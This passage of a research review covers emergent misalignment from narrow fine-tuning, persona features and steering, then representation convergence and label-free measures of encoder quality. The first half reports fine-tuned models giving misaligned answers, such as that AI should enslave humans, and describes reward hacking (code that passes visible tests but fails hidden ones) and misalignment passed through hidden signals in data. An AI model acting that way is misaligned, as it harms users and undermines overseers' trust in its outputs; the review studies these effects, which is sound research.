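The usual explanation begins with pretraining. A model that predicts web text has to predict many kinds of speakers, whose traits tend to come in groups. Someone who secretly sabotages a program, for instance, is also more likely than most people to lie or make threats. Researchers call a consistent pattern of traits a persona. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, write the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

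$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(p \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, p)$$

where $P(p \mid x)$ is the weight of persona $p$ for that prompt.

Suppose a model has a careful persona, which writes insecure code 5% of the time, and a malicious one, which does so 90% of the time and also gives harmful answers to half of all other questions. The malicious persona starts with almost no weight. Fine-tuning can reach 80% insecure code by raising that weight to 88% for every prompt, but the model would then give harmful answers to 44% of unrelated questions. Fine-tuning can also reach 80% by leaving the personas' weights unchanged and changing only how the careful persona writes code, which keeps the other answers harmless. Both solutions fit the training data equally well, so fine-tuning will produce the first only if something about the model or the training procedure favours it.

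### Insecure code and its controls

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the main case in *Nature*, having first reported it in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security vulnerability. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out requests. They also asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect *emergent misalignment*.

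Three control experiments narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it. Models trained to comply with harmful requests didn't become broadly misaligned either. They complied with such requests afterwards, whereas the insecure-code models typically still refused them. The third group was trained on the same insecure code, but with prompts in which the user asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. These models didn't become broadly misaligned either.

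Asking for answers in the form of Python code raised the misalignment rate, even in models that had seemed unaffected. In the persona formula, this would mean that the weight $P(p \mid x)$ rises most for prompts that resemble the training data. A test that uses only ordinary questions can therefore miss the misalignment.

None of this is a failure to learn the narrow task. If it were, misbehaviour elsewhere should be worst in the models that had learned the task badly. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found the opposite when they fine-tuned five open models on unsafe advice in one domain and tested them in others. Across many training settings, the rates of unsafe answers followed

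$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in the training domain, $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another domain, and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. With $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.6$, for example, a rate of 50% in the training domain goes with 31% elsewhere, and 84% goes with 54%. Models that learned the task better misbehaved more in other domains.

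The line is less reliable for a model that was not used to fit it. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model's rates from the other four, the median $R^2$ was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

The group behind the insecure-code experiment followed it in December 2025 with work on "weird generalization". *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes this as narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data generalising to broader behaviour, which would make emergent misalignment one instance of a wider tendency. OpenAI reported a more harmless instance in 2026, which *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Training had rewarded a chatbot for metaphors about creatures when it was playing a nerdy persona, and it began to mention goblins in conversations where they didn't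 belong. Most of the controlled experiments published in 2026 used models released in 2024 and 2025, so their exact rates may not hold for newer models.

### Internal features associated with a persona

If fine-tuning strengthens a persona from pretraining, some trace of it should be visible inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for one in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's pretraining data, which gave 2.1 million features. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, cars, law and other subjects, and looked for the features whose activity rose most on 44 test prompts.

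One of these features, called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on web text that quotes morally questionable characters. Its increase perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is a correlation, and it arose partly because the features were selected by their average increase in nine of the misaligned models. The feature also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

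Wang and colleagues also used steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's internal vectors, or subtracting it, while the model generates text. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The subtraction is better evidence about what fine-tuning did, because the addition shows only that the feature can produce misalignment, perhaps through a mechanism that fine-tuning never uses.

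Training on bad advice also weakens other features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the features whose activity fell most. The one that fell furthest is normally active at the start of the assistant's replies and on explanatory web text. Steering the misaligned models towards it brought misalignment below 1% without making the answers incoherent. But steering the original model away from such features often caused little misalignment. OpenAI concludes that these features protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona feature drives it.

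Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open models and added a baseline in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They steered each model with about 30 features whose descriptions mentioned topics such as jailbreaks, deception or sarcasm. About 20% of these features caused misalignment. The strongest produced a misalignment rate of 62% in Gemma 3 27B, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. In the three models with a reported baseline, features drawn at random from those that had increased most almost never caused misalignment. How much a feature increased in fine-tuning didn't predict how strongly it affected behaviour, which is a good reason not to treat the correlations as causes.

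A persona can involve more than one direction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its misalignment rate from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Two methods of steering towards honesty raised that score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above its original level, but reduced the misalignment rate only to between 20% and 25%.

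### Why training favours the general solution

The features show what changes, but not why training changes a whole persona when changing the coding behaviour would be enough. Turner, Soligo and their colleagues compared the general solution, which changes the persona, with the narrow one, which changes only the coding behaviour. According to Zhang and colleagues, they found the general solution much easier to reach, on measures of efficiency and stability. An efficient solution is probably one that lowers the training loss a lot for a small change to the weights, and a stable one is probably one that survives small disturbances. A persona that already exists could offer both, because fine-tuning only has to strengthen it, whereas the narrow solution has to change the answers to coding requests and leave everything else as it was.

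This comparison shows a difference between two solutions that would explain the outcome if training tends to find efficient and stable solutions. It is more than a simple correlation, but it does not involve intervening on the representation. The same researchers had earlier used interventions to provide evidence that different kinds of bad data lead to similar internal changes. According to Wang and colleagues, the researchers took the average difference between a model's internal vectors for misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this difference to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many differently trained models made them more aligned.

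Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrow solution by varying only the learning-rate schedule. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with schedules that fell smoothly, restarted, or cycled up and down. No run had clearly better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. The result comes from one model and one dataset, but it suggests that ordinary changes to the schedule don't lead training away from the general solution.

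Restricting which layers can change has more effect than adjusting weight decay. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on unsafe medical advice, the slope $\beta$ for unsafe advice about home repairs was 0.63. When they trained only the last three, it was 0.37, so the same gain in the training domain came with a smaller increase in unsafe advice about home repairs. Changing the strength of weight decay in one of their models altered the slope by at most 0.13. Because the layer restriction is an intervention on training, its effect shows that the spread isn't an unavoidable result of learning the task. The persona explanation doesn't obviously predict this pattern, though, since steering worked best in the middle layers. For sycophancy, the choice of layers hardly mattered, and the models were about as sycophantic in new domains as in the one they were trained on.

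### What the data imply about the speaker

Betley and colleagues suggest that the perceived intent of the assistant causes the misalignment, rather than the content of its answers alone. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues turn this into a causal account. The person who assembles a dataset chooses the task and, often unintentionally, a persona that appears in every example. The two are then perfectly correlated in the data, and training can't tell which one it is supposed to teach. In the terms used for image encoders, the persona is a spurious feature of the fine-tuning set. (They use the same idea to find the persona's direction in the weight changes and remove it.)

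The control in which users ask for insecure code is the best evidence for this account. Both datasets contain the same answers, so the code itself can't explain why only one causes broad misalignment. But the request both makes the assistant look helpful and gives the model a cue for when to write insecure code. The model may have learned to write it only when asked, and the test questions contain no such request. Replacing the request with an equally distinctive cue unrelated to the assistant's motives could separate these explanations. If the misalignment then appeared even on questions without the cue, intent would be the better explanation.

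Misalignment learned from number sequences is harder to explain by the intent behind the training data. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained GPT-4o on the results without the instructions. GPT-4o became misaligned, most clearly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. It might have inferred the speaker's character from numbers with bad associations, such as 666, which were common in the data. However, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that sequences from a misaligned model can still pass on misalignment after such numbers are removed, which leaves a human reader no way to infer that the speaker is malicious.

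Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini by reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and receives only a score. Rewarding incorrect answers made it misaligned too, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". Because the model was trained on its own answers, hidden traces of another model can't be the whole explanation either. A score also carries far less information than a set of example answers, which supports the view that the broader behaviour was already easy to reach from the original model.

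Results for human-written text conflict. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. But Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment after training on chemistry questions with human-written answers. The question-and-answer format may explain the difference, because a bad answer to a user's question is an example of how the assistant itself behaves, whereas a story about a villain describes a character.

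### Pretraining, post-training or forgetting

The personas might instead come from post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Teaching a model to avoid harm could link different kinds of harm, so that training it to cause one kind also weakens its avoidance of the others. To test this, Betley and colleagues trained a base model, which had only been pretrained, on the insecure code. It answered every question with code, so they placed the test questions inside a programming task. The base model gave misaligned answers even more often than its post-trained counterpart, while base models trained on secure code did not. The exact rates are uncertain because some answers, such as a web page that displays "join my cult", are both insecure code and misaligned. Still, post-training doesn't seem necessary for the effect.

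The system prompt used in fine-tuning can affect how far a learned behaviour spreads. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models on four behaviours under 15 system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation. They measured how far each prompt moved a model's internal vectors from those of its default assistant persona. Behaviours learned under prompts close to the default spread more widely to other prompts, while those learned under distant prompts tended to stay confined to the prompt used in training. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the default and how narrowly the behaviour spread was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

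In one experiment, researchers first trained a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would by default. When they then taught it sycophancy under that prompt, the gap between its sycophancy there and under other prompts was 5.6 points, compared with 26.0 without the first step. For reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones, the gap fell from 18.5 points to about zero. Pretraining could thus determine which traits go together, while post-training creates a default persona through which those traits appear in most conversations.

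Forgetting is another possible cause. Any further training can erode what a model learned in post-training, and its answers may drift back towards those of the base model. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this. Fine-tuned models tended to score worse for harmlessness on questions where the pretrained model also scored worse, with an average correlation of about 0.3 on the two larger question sets. Fine-tuning on even the most upvoted chemistry answers caused some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted answers caused more.

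If forgetting alone caused the misalignment, harmless data should do similar damage, but the models trained on secure code and correct advice in the other experiments stayed aligned. Wang and colleagues also found that only 35 training steps on correct health advice, with four examples per step, reduced a misaligned GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.5%. This quick recovery suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed the aligned behaviour rather than erased it. Zhang and colleagues compared a model trained on good answers with one trained on bad answers to the same questions, which helps to separate the effect of forgetting from that of the bad answers. Forgetting should affect both models, so only the difference between them can come from the quality of the answers.

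All these experiments start from a finished base model, so they can't show which pretraining text created the links between traits. Finding out would require pretraining two models, one with stories in which malicious traits appear together and one without, then giving both the same post-training and fine-tuning them on the same insecure code. If the links come from such stories, misalignment should spread less in the model pretrained without them.

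## Whether more data and larger models repair the structure

Many of the experiments so far used small encoders or small datasets, so the faults they found might disappear with scale. The best-known argument for expecting this is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks with different data and objectives are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the reality behind the data. If the hypothesis is right, a large enough encoder should separate a bird from its background because the two are separate in the world.

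### The case for convergence

The dimensions of two models' vectors have no common order, so comparing the vectors number by number would be meaningless. Huh and colleagues instead check whether both models give an example the same neighbours. Over $n$ examples, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k(i)\cap N'_k(i)|}{k}$$

where $N_k(i)$ and $N'_k(i)$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of example $i$ in the two models. If the models share 3 of an example's 10 nearest neighbours, that example scores 0.3. The measure also works for a vision model and a language model, provided one receives photographs and the other receives their captions.

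Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. On captioned images from Wikipedia, language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more similar to those of vision models. But the similarity score between vision and language models only reached 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

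Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger models can represent more functions, so they are more likely to include the best one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size.

They also prove convergence for an idealised world in which a picture or a text captures an event without losing any information. Suppose a contrastive learner treats observations close together in time as positive pairs. Up to a constant, the dot product of two vectors from the best encoder is then

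$$K(x,x') = \log\frac{P(x,x')}{P(x)\,P(x')}$$

This is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two observations occur together than by chance. Pictures and texts of the same events have the same probabilities of occurring together, so the best encoders for both have the same $K$.

### Recalculating the evidence

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can seem to agree more for purely statistical reasons. Wider models produce vectors with more dimensions, and measures such as CKA (centred kernel alignment, which compares the similarities between all pairs of examples) give unrelated vectors higher scores as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of examples. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Going from 12 to 48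 layers in each model increases the number of pairs from 144 to 2,304, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and recalculated the best-layer score after each shuffle. If $c$ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed, a raw score $s$ becomes $(s-c)/(1-c)$, or zero if $s$ is below $c$. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with $c = 0.5$ becomes 0.2. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between capability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which examples are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

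In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues argue that the important difference is between relations and distances, rather than between local and global structure. They connected all the examples in each model with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models shared. This global measure also tended to rise with model size after the correction. They then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length. When a 1% difference in length reduced the weight to 0.37, less than 6% of the original agreement remained. Some decline was inevitable under such a strict test, but the increase with model size also became weaker.

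Shared neighbours may also be less informative than they seem. In a collection of 1,024 images, an example's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the collection, so two models can agree just by recognising the same broad category. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore searched for neighbours in much larger collections. There, a vision model might match a car to others in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to others that name the same make. With 15 million images, the overlap between DINOv2's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

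Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so collection size alone doesn't explain the drop. When Koepke and colleagues let $k$ grow to 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. The two kinds of model therefore seem to agree on broad categories but arrange the examples within them differently. Many faults in image encoders concern these finer distinctions, such as between species of fish or between healthy and malignant tissue.

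Koepke and colleagues also tested whether newer language models continue the original trend. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the models' agreement with DINOv2 levelled off, but the trend partly continued on benchmarks closer to next-word prediction. Longer training doesn't reliably increase agreement either. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), agreement between models rose, fell or stayed the same with further training, depending on the model and environment.

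Some of the agreement between models' representations may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA (a measure of representational similarity) of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to their shared transformer architecture.

Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show that their representations are accurate. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that, under the hypothesis as it stands, a spurious correlation could be mistaken for a representation of reality. For example, probes could identify the medical centre from all 20 pathology encoders in the PathoROB benchmark. Two encoders that both grouped tissue by hospital would share many neighbours for that reason.

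### Agreement through a shared training signal

The contexture theory offers another explanation for convergence. Zhai and colleagues argue that as a model grows, it can better approximate the top directions of the similarity defined by its training signal. Large models could then learn similar representations because their training signals are similar. People design those signals, so the models need not be converging on the structure of reality.

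The two theories are closely related because Huh and colleagues' formula takes the logarithm of the same ratio that the contexture theory uses to define similarity. They differ mainly in where the pairs come from. In Huh and colleagues' idealised world, the pairs are events close together in time, and observing them loses no information. SimCLR's pairs come from augmentations that engineers chose, and these can lose information, as when a crop removes the bird from the image.

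The earlier graph with four equally common groups of bird photographs shows the consequence. Each group contains a quarter of the views, so $K$ is the logarithm of the pairing probability divided by 0.25. For a view of a waterbird on water, this gives:

| Other view | Pairing probability | $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.70 | 1.03 |
| Landbird on water | 0.18 | −0.33 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.08 | −1.14 |
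| Landbird on land | 0.04 | −1.83 |

An encoder that reproduced $K$ exactly would place a photograph of a waterbird on water closer to one of a landbird on water than to one of a waterbird on land. More photographs of the same kind would only help the encoder estimate $K$ more accurately, and a larger network would only help it fit $K$.

In Zhai and colleagues' abalone experiment, agreement with the exact solution rose to about 0.9 as the networks grew, then stopped improving or declined. With three hidden layers, it was highest at a width of 512. Zhai and colleagues suspect the wider networks were harder to train, since they can represent everything narrower ones can. All the networks trained for the same number of epochs, and longer training might have removed the decline.

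The best networks also shared more than 80% of their nearest neighbours with the exact solution. Zhai and colleagues contrast this with the scores below 0.2 in Huh and colleagues' work, but the comparison is uneven because the abalone networks were approximating the solution to their own training task, whereas Huh and colleagues compared models trained on different kinds of data.

One small table is very little evidence about foundation models. The experiment shows only that returns can diminish once a network is close to the best solution for its signal. Nobody can compute that solution for an encoder trained on a billion photographs, so we don't know how close current encoders are to it or how much they could still gain from being larger.

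### When longer training makes local features worse

In DINOv3's training, scale improved one part of the representation and damaged another. A vision transformer divides an image into small patches and produces a vector for each patch and one for the whole image. The patch vectors matter for tasks such as outlining objects or estimating depth. *DINOv3* reports that the patch vectors gradually got worse in long training runs of models with more than about 300 million parameters. According to *HERO* (2026), which describes an encoder for cancer pathology, the representation of the whole image kept improving at the same time.

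*DINOv3* attributes the decline to a conflict between the two goals, since training for high-level understanding can reduce the quality of local features. Its remedy, Gram anchoring, adds another term to the loss. If $p_i$ is the vector of patch $i$, the Gram matrix of an image has the entries

$$G_{ij} = p_i \cdot p_j$$

and so records how similar each patch is to every other. The new term pulls this matrix towards the one from an earlier checkpoint, saved before the patch vectors had deteriorated. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so the vectors can still change as long as their relations stay similar. With this term, Meta could train a model of 7 billion parameters with much better local features than DINOv2.

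*HERO* applied the same method for a further 20,000 training steps, with a checkpoint from step 200,000 as the anchor. However, the method's effects seem to vary. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) compared standard Gram anchoring with a version anchored to a DINO checkpoint. In a medium-sized transformer, the DINO-anchored version made it much easier to match corresponding patches, but had little consistent effect on how well the vectors preserved the image's appearance. In a larger transformer, it helped to preserve appearance in the deep layers but didn't consistently improve matching.

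DINOv3 is good evidence that scaling can make a representation worse for some tasks, and that changing the training signal can correct this. But anchoring to an earlier checkpoint can only preserve relations that checkpoint had learned. If the checkpoint matched patches by the hospital's stain, anchoring would tend to preserve those matches too.

### Rare concepts in large datasets

More data should help most with things that a model has rarely encountered. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how much it helps. They took 4,029 concepts from standard tests and counted how often each occurred in both the image and the caption of a training example. The training sets ranged from about 3 million to 400 million examples. For CLIP models, zero-shot accuracy followed

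$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\log_{10} f$$

where $f$ is the concept's frequency, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the test. Each tenfold increase in frequency therefore brings about the same gain. The same pattern held for models that generate images from text.

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on frequent concepts only because the training set contains images very similar to the test images. They removed the 50 million most similar examples from a set of 200 million and trained a new model on the rest. Frequency still predicted accuracy. Rare concepts may also be inherently harder, as obscure aircraft models probably are, so frequency may not explain the whole trend.

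If the formula holds, collecting more data of the same kind helps rare and common concepts equally. Suppose $b$ is 10 percentage points. A concept with 100 examples then scores 20 points lower than one with 10,000. Ten times as much data raises both scores by 10 points without changing the gap, at least until the common concept approaches 100%. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies were strongly correlated across the training sets, even though their creators had collected and filtered them differently. Another crawl of the web may therefore leave mostly the same concepts rare.

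### Which faults shrink with scale

Scale reduced reliance on spurious features in several of the earlier results. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was much higher with a large DINOv2 encoder than with a small one, and much higher with SimSiam after training on ImageNet than after training on the Waterbirds images alone. Among pathology encoders, those with larger training sets also tended to be more robust to differences between hospitals. But only the DINOv2 comparison comes close to isolating the effect of model size. ImageNet is both larger and more varied than Waterbirds, and the pathology encoders differ in many other ways.

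More data can help in two ways, even if the correlations stay the same. A tenfold larger version of Waterbirds would have about 560 waterbirds on land instead of 56. It would be harder for a probe to fit so many exceptions through noise, and an encoder could estimate the weaker directions of the similarity more accurately. But the share of exceptions wouldn't change, so the similarity itself wouldn't either. Huh and colleagues similarly expect larger models to amplify the social biases in their data less, but to reflect those biases more accurately rather than remove them.

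A larger representation can also keep directions that a smaller one has to drop. In the four-group graph, adding one more direction lets the representation include the bird type. The bird type is still outweighed, but balanced labels can then correct the probe. Extra dimensions don't always preserve a feature, as Xue and colleagues proved for data where nearly every image has its own irrelevant feature.

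Collecting different photographs can help more than collecting additional ones of the same kind, because it changes the correlation between bird and background. Even removing that correlation may not be enough, since the background was the stronger feature in the four-group graph, where the two were independent. To make the bird the stronger feature, engineers would have to crop differently or find photographs in which the bird fills more of the frame.

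## How a poor representation is detected

Engineers who change the crops or collect different photographs need a way to tell whether the new encoder is better. They can't rely on the training loss, since encoders with the same loss can differ greatly in what they represent. They also don't have labels for every future task. Researchers have therefore proposed measures that can be computed from the encoder's vectors alone.

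### Effective rank

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, propose counting how many directions the vectors use. Put the vectors of many images into a matrix, with one row per image, and compute its singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how far the vectors extend along each direction. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents numerical errors, the effective rank is

$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

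The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values. If two singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 2. If the two shares are instead 0.9 and 0.1, it is 1.38. A low value is a sign of dimensional collapse.

A higher rank is preferred because a linear probe can combine the directions in a representation but can't create new ones. If a task with many classes needs more directions than the vectors have, some error will remain whatever the probe's weights are. Once the rank exceeds the number of classes, this is no longer a reason to prefer a higher rank.

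Garrido and colleagues tested the measure on 110 models from five training methods, computing it on the projector's output. Within each method, models with a higher effective rank tended to have higher probe accuracy. Choosing training settings by effective rank instead of labelled ImageNet accuracy lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average. A high rank was necessary but not sufficient for good performance. On a dataset of car models, for example, the best VICReg encoder was not the one with the highest rank. Garrido and colleagues advise using the measure only to compare runs of the same method.

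### α-ReQ, LiDAR and the contexture metric

α-ReQ measures how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next. It sorts the eigenvalues of the vectors' covariance matrix and fits the power law $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0$ all directions have equal variance, and with a large $\alpha$ a few directions have most of it. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) reports that encoders with $\alpha$ close to 1 tend to do better on downstream tasks.

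The measure can fail badly. When Garrido and colleagues used it to choose VICReg's learning rate, it selected a model with 36.2% accuracy on ImageNet after the projector, while effective rank selected one with 59.7%, the best available. The estimate of $\alpha$ also depends on which part of the spectrum one fits.

LiDAR tries to count only the directions that help with the training task. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, point out that multiplying all vectors by a matrix can change the spectrum arbitrarily, and that even a random network can have a high effective rank. They treat each image as a class of its own, whose members are its augmented views, and compute

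$$\Sigma_{\text{lidar}} = \Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$$

where $\Sigma_b$ is the covariance of the images' average vectors and $\Sigma_w$ is the average covariance among views of the same image. A direction counts for more if it separates images and varies little between views of one image. LiDAR is the effective rank of this matrix, with its eigenvalues in place of the singular values.

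Thilak and colleagues compared the ranking of models by each measure with their ranking by ImageNet probe accuracy. These are the rank correlations (Kendall's $\tau$), including a version of RankMe that uses augmented images:

| Training method | RankMe | RankMe, augmented images | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
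| VICReg | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

Without ties, a correlation of 0.82 means that the measure orders 91% of model pairs correctly. Some of LiDAR's advantage for I-JEPA comes from using augmented images. When Thilak and colleagues varied all of I-JEPA's settings at random, RankMe with augmented images had a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for LiDAR. LiDAR's correlation with accuracy could be negative when they computed LiDAR on VICReg's high-dimensional projector output. LiDAR values are also hard to compare across methods because they depend on how each method makes its positive pairs.

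The contexture metric evaluates the training signal rather than a finished encoder. For an encoder with $d$ outputs, the version that Zhai and colleagues use in their experiments is

$$\tau_d = \frac{1}{1-s_{d+1}^2} + \frac{S_d}{S_{512}}$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th largest singular value of the association between input and context, $S_k$ is the sum of the squares of the first $k$ singular values, and 512 is the largest number of outputs they consider. The first term is large if the encoder drops a strong direction. The second grows with the number of directions kept, because a probe needs more labels to use them. The smallest $\tau_d$ over all $d$ is the score, and a lower score predicts a lower error.

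Zhai and colleagues tested the score with 140 contexts on each of 28 small datasets. The median correlation between the score and the actual error was 0.59, but correlations on individual datasets ranged from −0.35 to 0.94. The score worked poorly for comparing different types of context. It also favours a moderately strong association, which isn't best for every task. On the abalone data, the weakest of three contexts gave the lowest error because the target depended mostly on the top few directions. On handwritten digits, where the target was spread over many directions, the strongest context gave the lowest error.

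### Tests across many models and within one run

*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) compared seven label-free measures on 260 vision models, most of them supervised. It used the encoder's output because public model libraries rarely include the projector. Across all models, the correlation between effective rank and probe accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.46 on six datasets. Within a single architecture, the correlation was much stronger and statistically significant in 23 of 24 cases. For α-ReQ, models with $\alpha$ below 1 tended to have lower accuracy on three datasets as $\alpha$ approached its supposed ideal of 1.

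The most reliable measure was intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many numbers are needed to describe the vectors locally, using the distances from each vector to its two nearest neighbours. Models with a lower intrinsic dimension tended to be more accurate on all six datasets, but the correlation was only −0.18 for recognising scenes and −0.21 for satellite images, compared with −0.76 for flowers. For ResNets, the correlation was not significant on four of the six datasets. Among the 32 purely self-supervised models, intrinsic dimension predicted accuracy well on every dataset except the satellite images, while effective rank was reliable on only two.

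Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tested whether measures of representation quality register an encoder getting worse during training, which comparing finished models doesn't show. The study used small LeJEPA encoders and synthetic images generated from three known factors. In nine of ten runs, the accuracy of linear readouts of the factors rose, then dropped suddenly and never returned to its peak. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling and effective rank rose. Eight of eleven label-free signals had better values in the runs that declined than in comparable runs that didn't.

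Checkpoints chosen by loss, effective rank or LiDAR score fell short of the best checkpoint by a median of 0.21 in $R^2$, which was no better than taking the last one. Standard methods for detecting sudden changes did little better. The best combination of method and signal, chosen with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the decline in 9 of 26 cases.

The experiment used one image generator and a simplified training recipe, so it doesn't show how common such declines are. The two views of each image also shared all three factors exactly, and the decline disappeared when the views' shape factors were only partly correlated. But the experiment does show that effective rank can rise while the representation loses information that a linear probe could previously recover.

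### The same spectrum with opposite faults

The four-group graph of bird photographs shows why these measures have a common limit. In that graph, augmentation changed only the bird type with probability 0.18 and only the background with probability 0.08. Exchanging these two probabilities has this effect on the eigenvalues:

| Direction | Original graph | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 |
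| Background | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Bird type | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Product of the two | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The two graphs have the same four eigenvalues. The best encoder scales each direction by the square root of its eigenvalue, so in both cases the singular values are proportional to 1, 0.87, 0.75 and 0.69, and the effective rank is about 3.96. An encoder with only two dimensions would keep the constant direction and one other, which is the background in the original graph and the bird type after the exchange. These two smaller encoders also have equal effective ranks, even though the first is useless for classifying the birds and the second is perfect.

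α-ReQ and the contexture metric also use only the spectrum, so they don't change either. LiDAR fares no better, even though it takes the training task into account. For a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the variance between photographs is proportional to $\lambda$ and the variance between views of one photograph to $1-\lambda$. LiDAR's matrix therefore has the eigenvalues $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, which are 3.17, 1.27 and 0.92, and LiDAR is 2.60 for both graphs. A background that survives cropping counts as useful because it does help to solve the training task.

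After the exchange, the vectors occupy the same points as before, except that two axes are swapped. The distances between the points are unchanged, so intrinsic dimension can't distinguish the encoders any more than the spectrum can. Only which photograph maps to which point has changed, so a test must take into account what the photographs show to detect the difference.

Zhai and colleagues concede that no task-independent measure can work for every task, because one can always construct a task on which it fails. Label-free measures remain useful for detecting collapse and choosing among similar runs, but they can't distinguish core features from spurious ones.

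### Probing for a suspected feature

If engineers suspect that an encoder has lost the bird type or relies on the background, they can label some photographs with both and fit a probe for each. The results are easy to misread without a few controls.

An untrained network gives a baseline for the probe's score, because even random weights preserve some information about the input, such as the positions in Kutluozen and colleagues' cartoon scenes. The groups in the probe's data must also be balanced, or a probe for bird type can score well using only the background.

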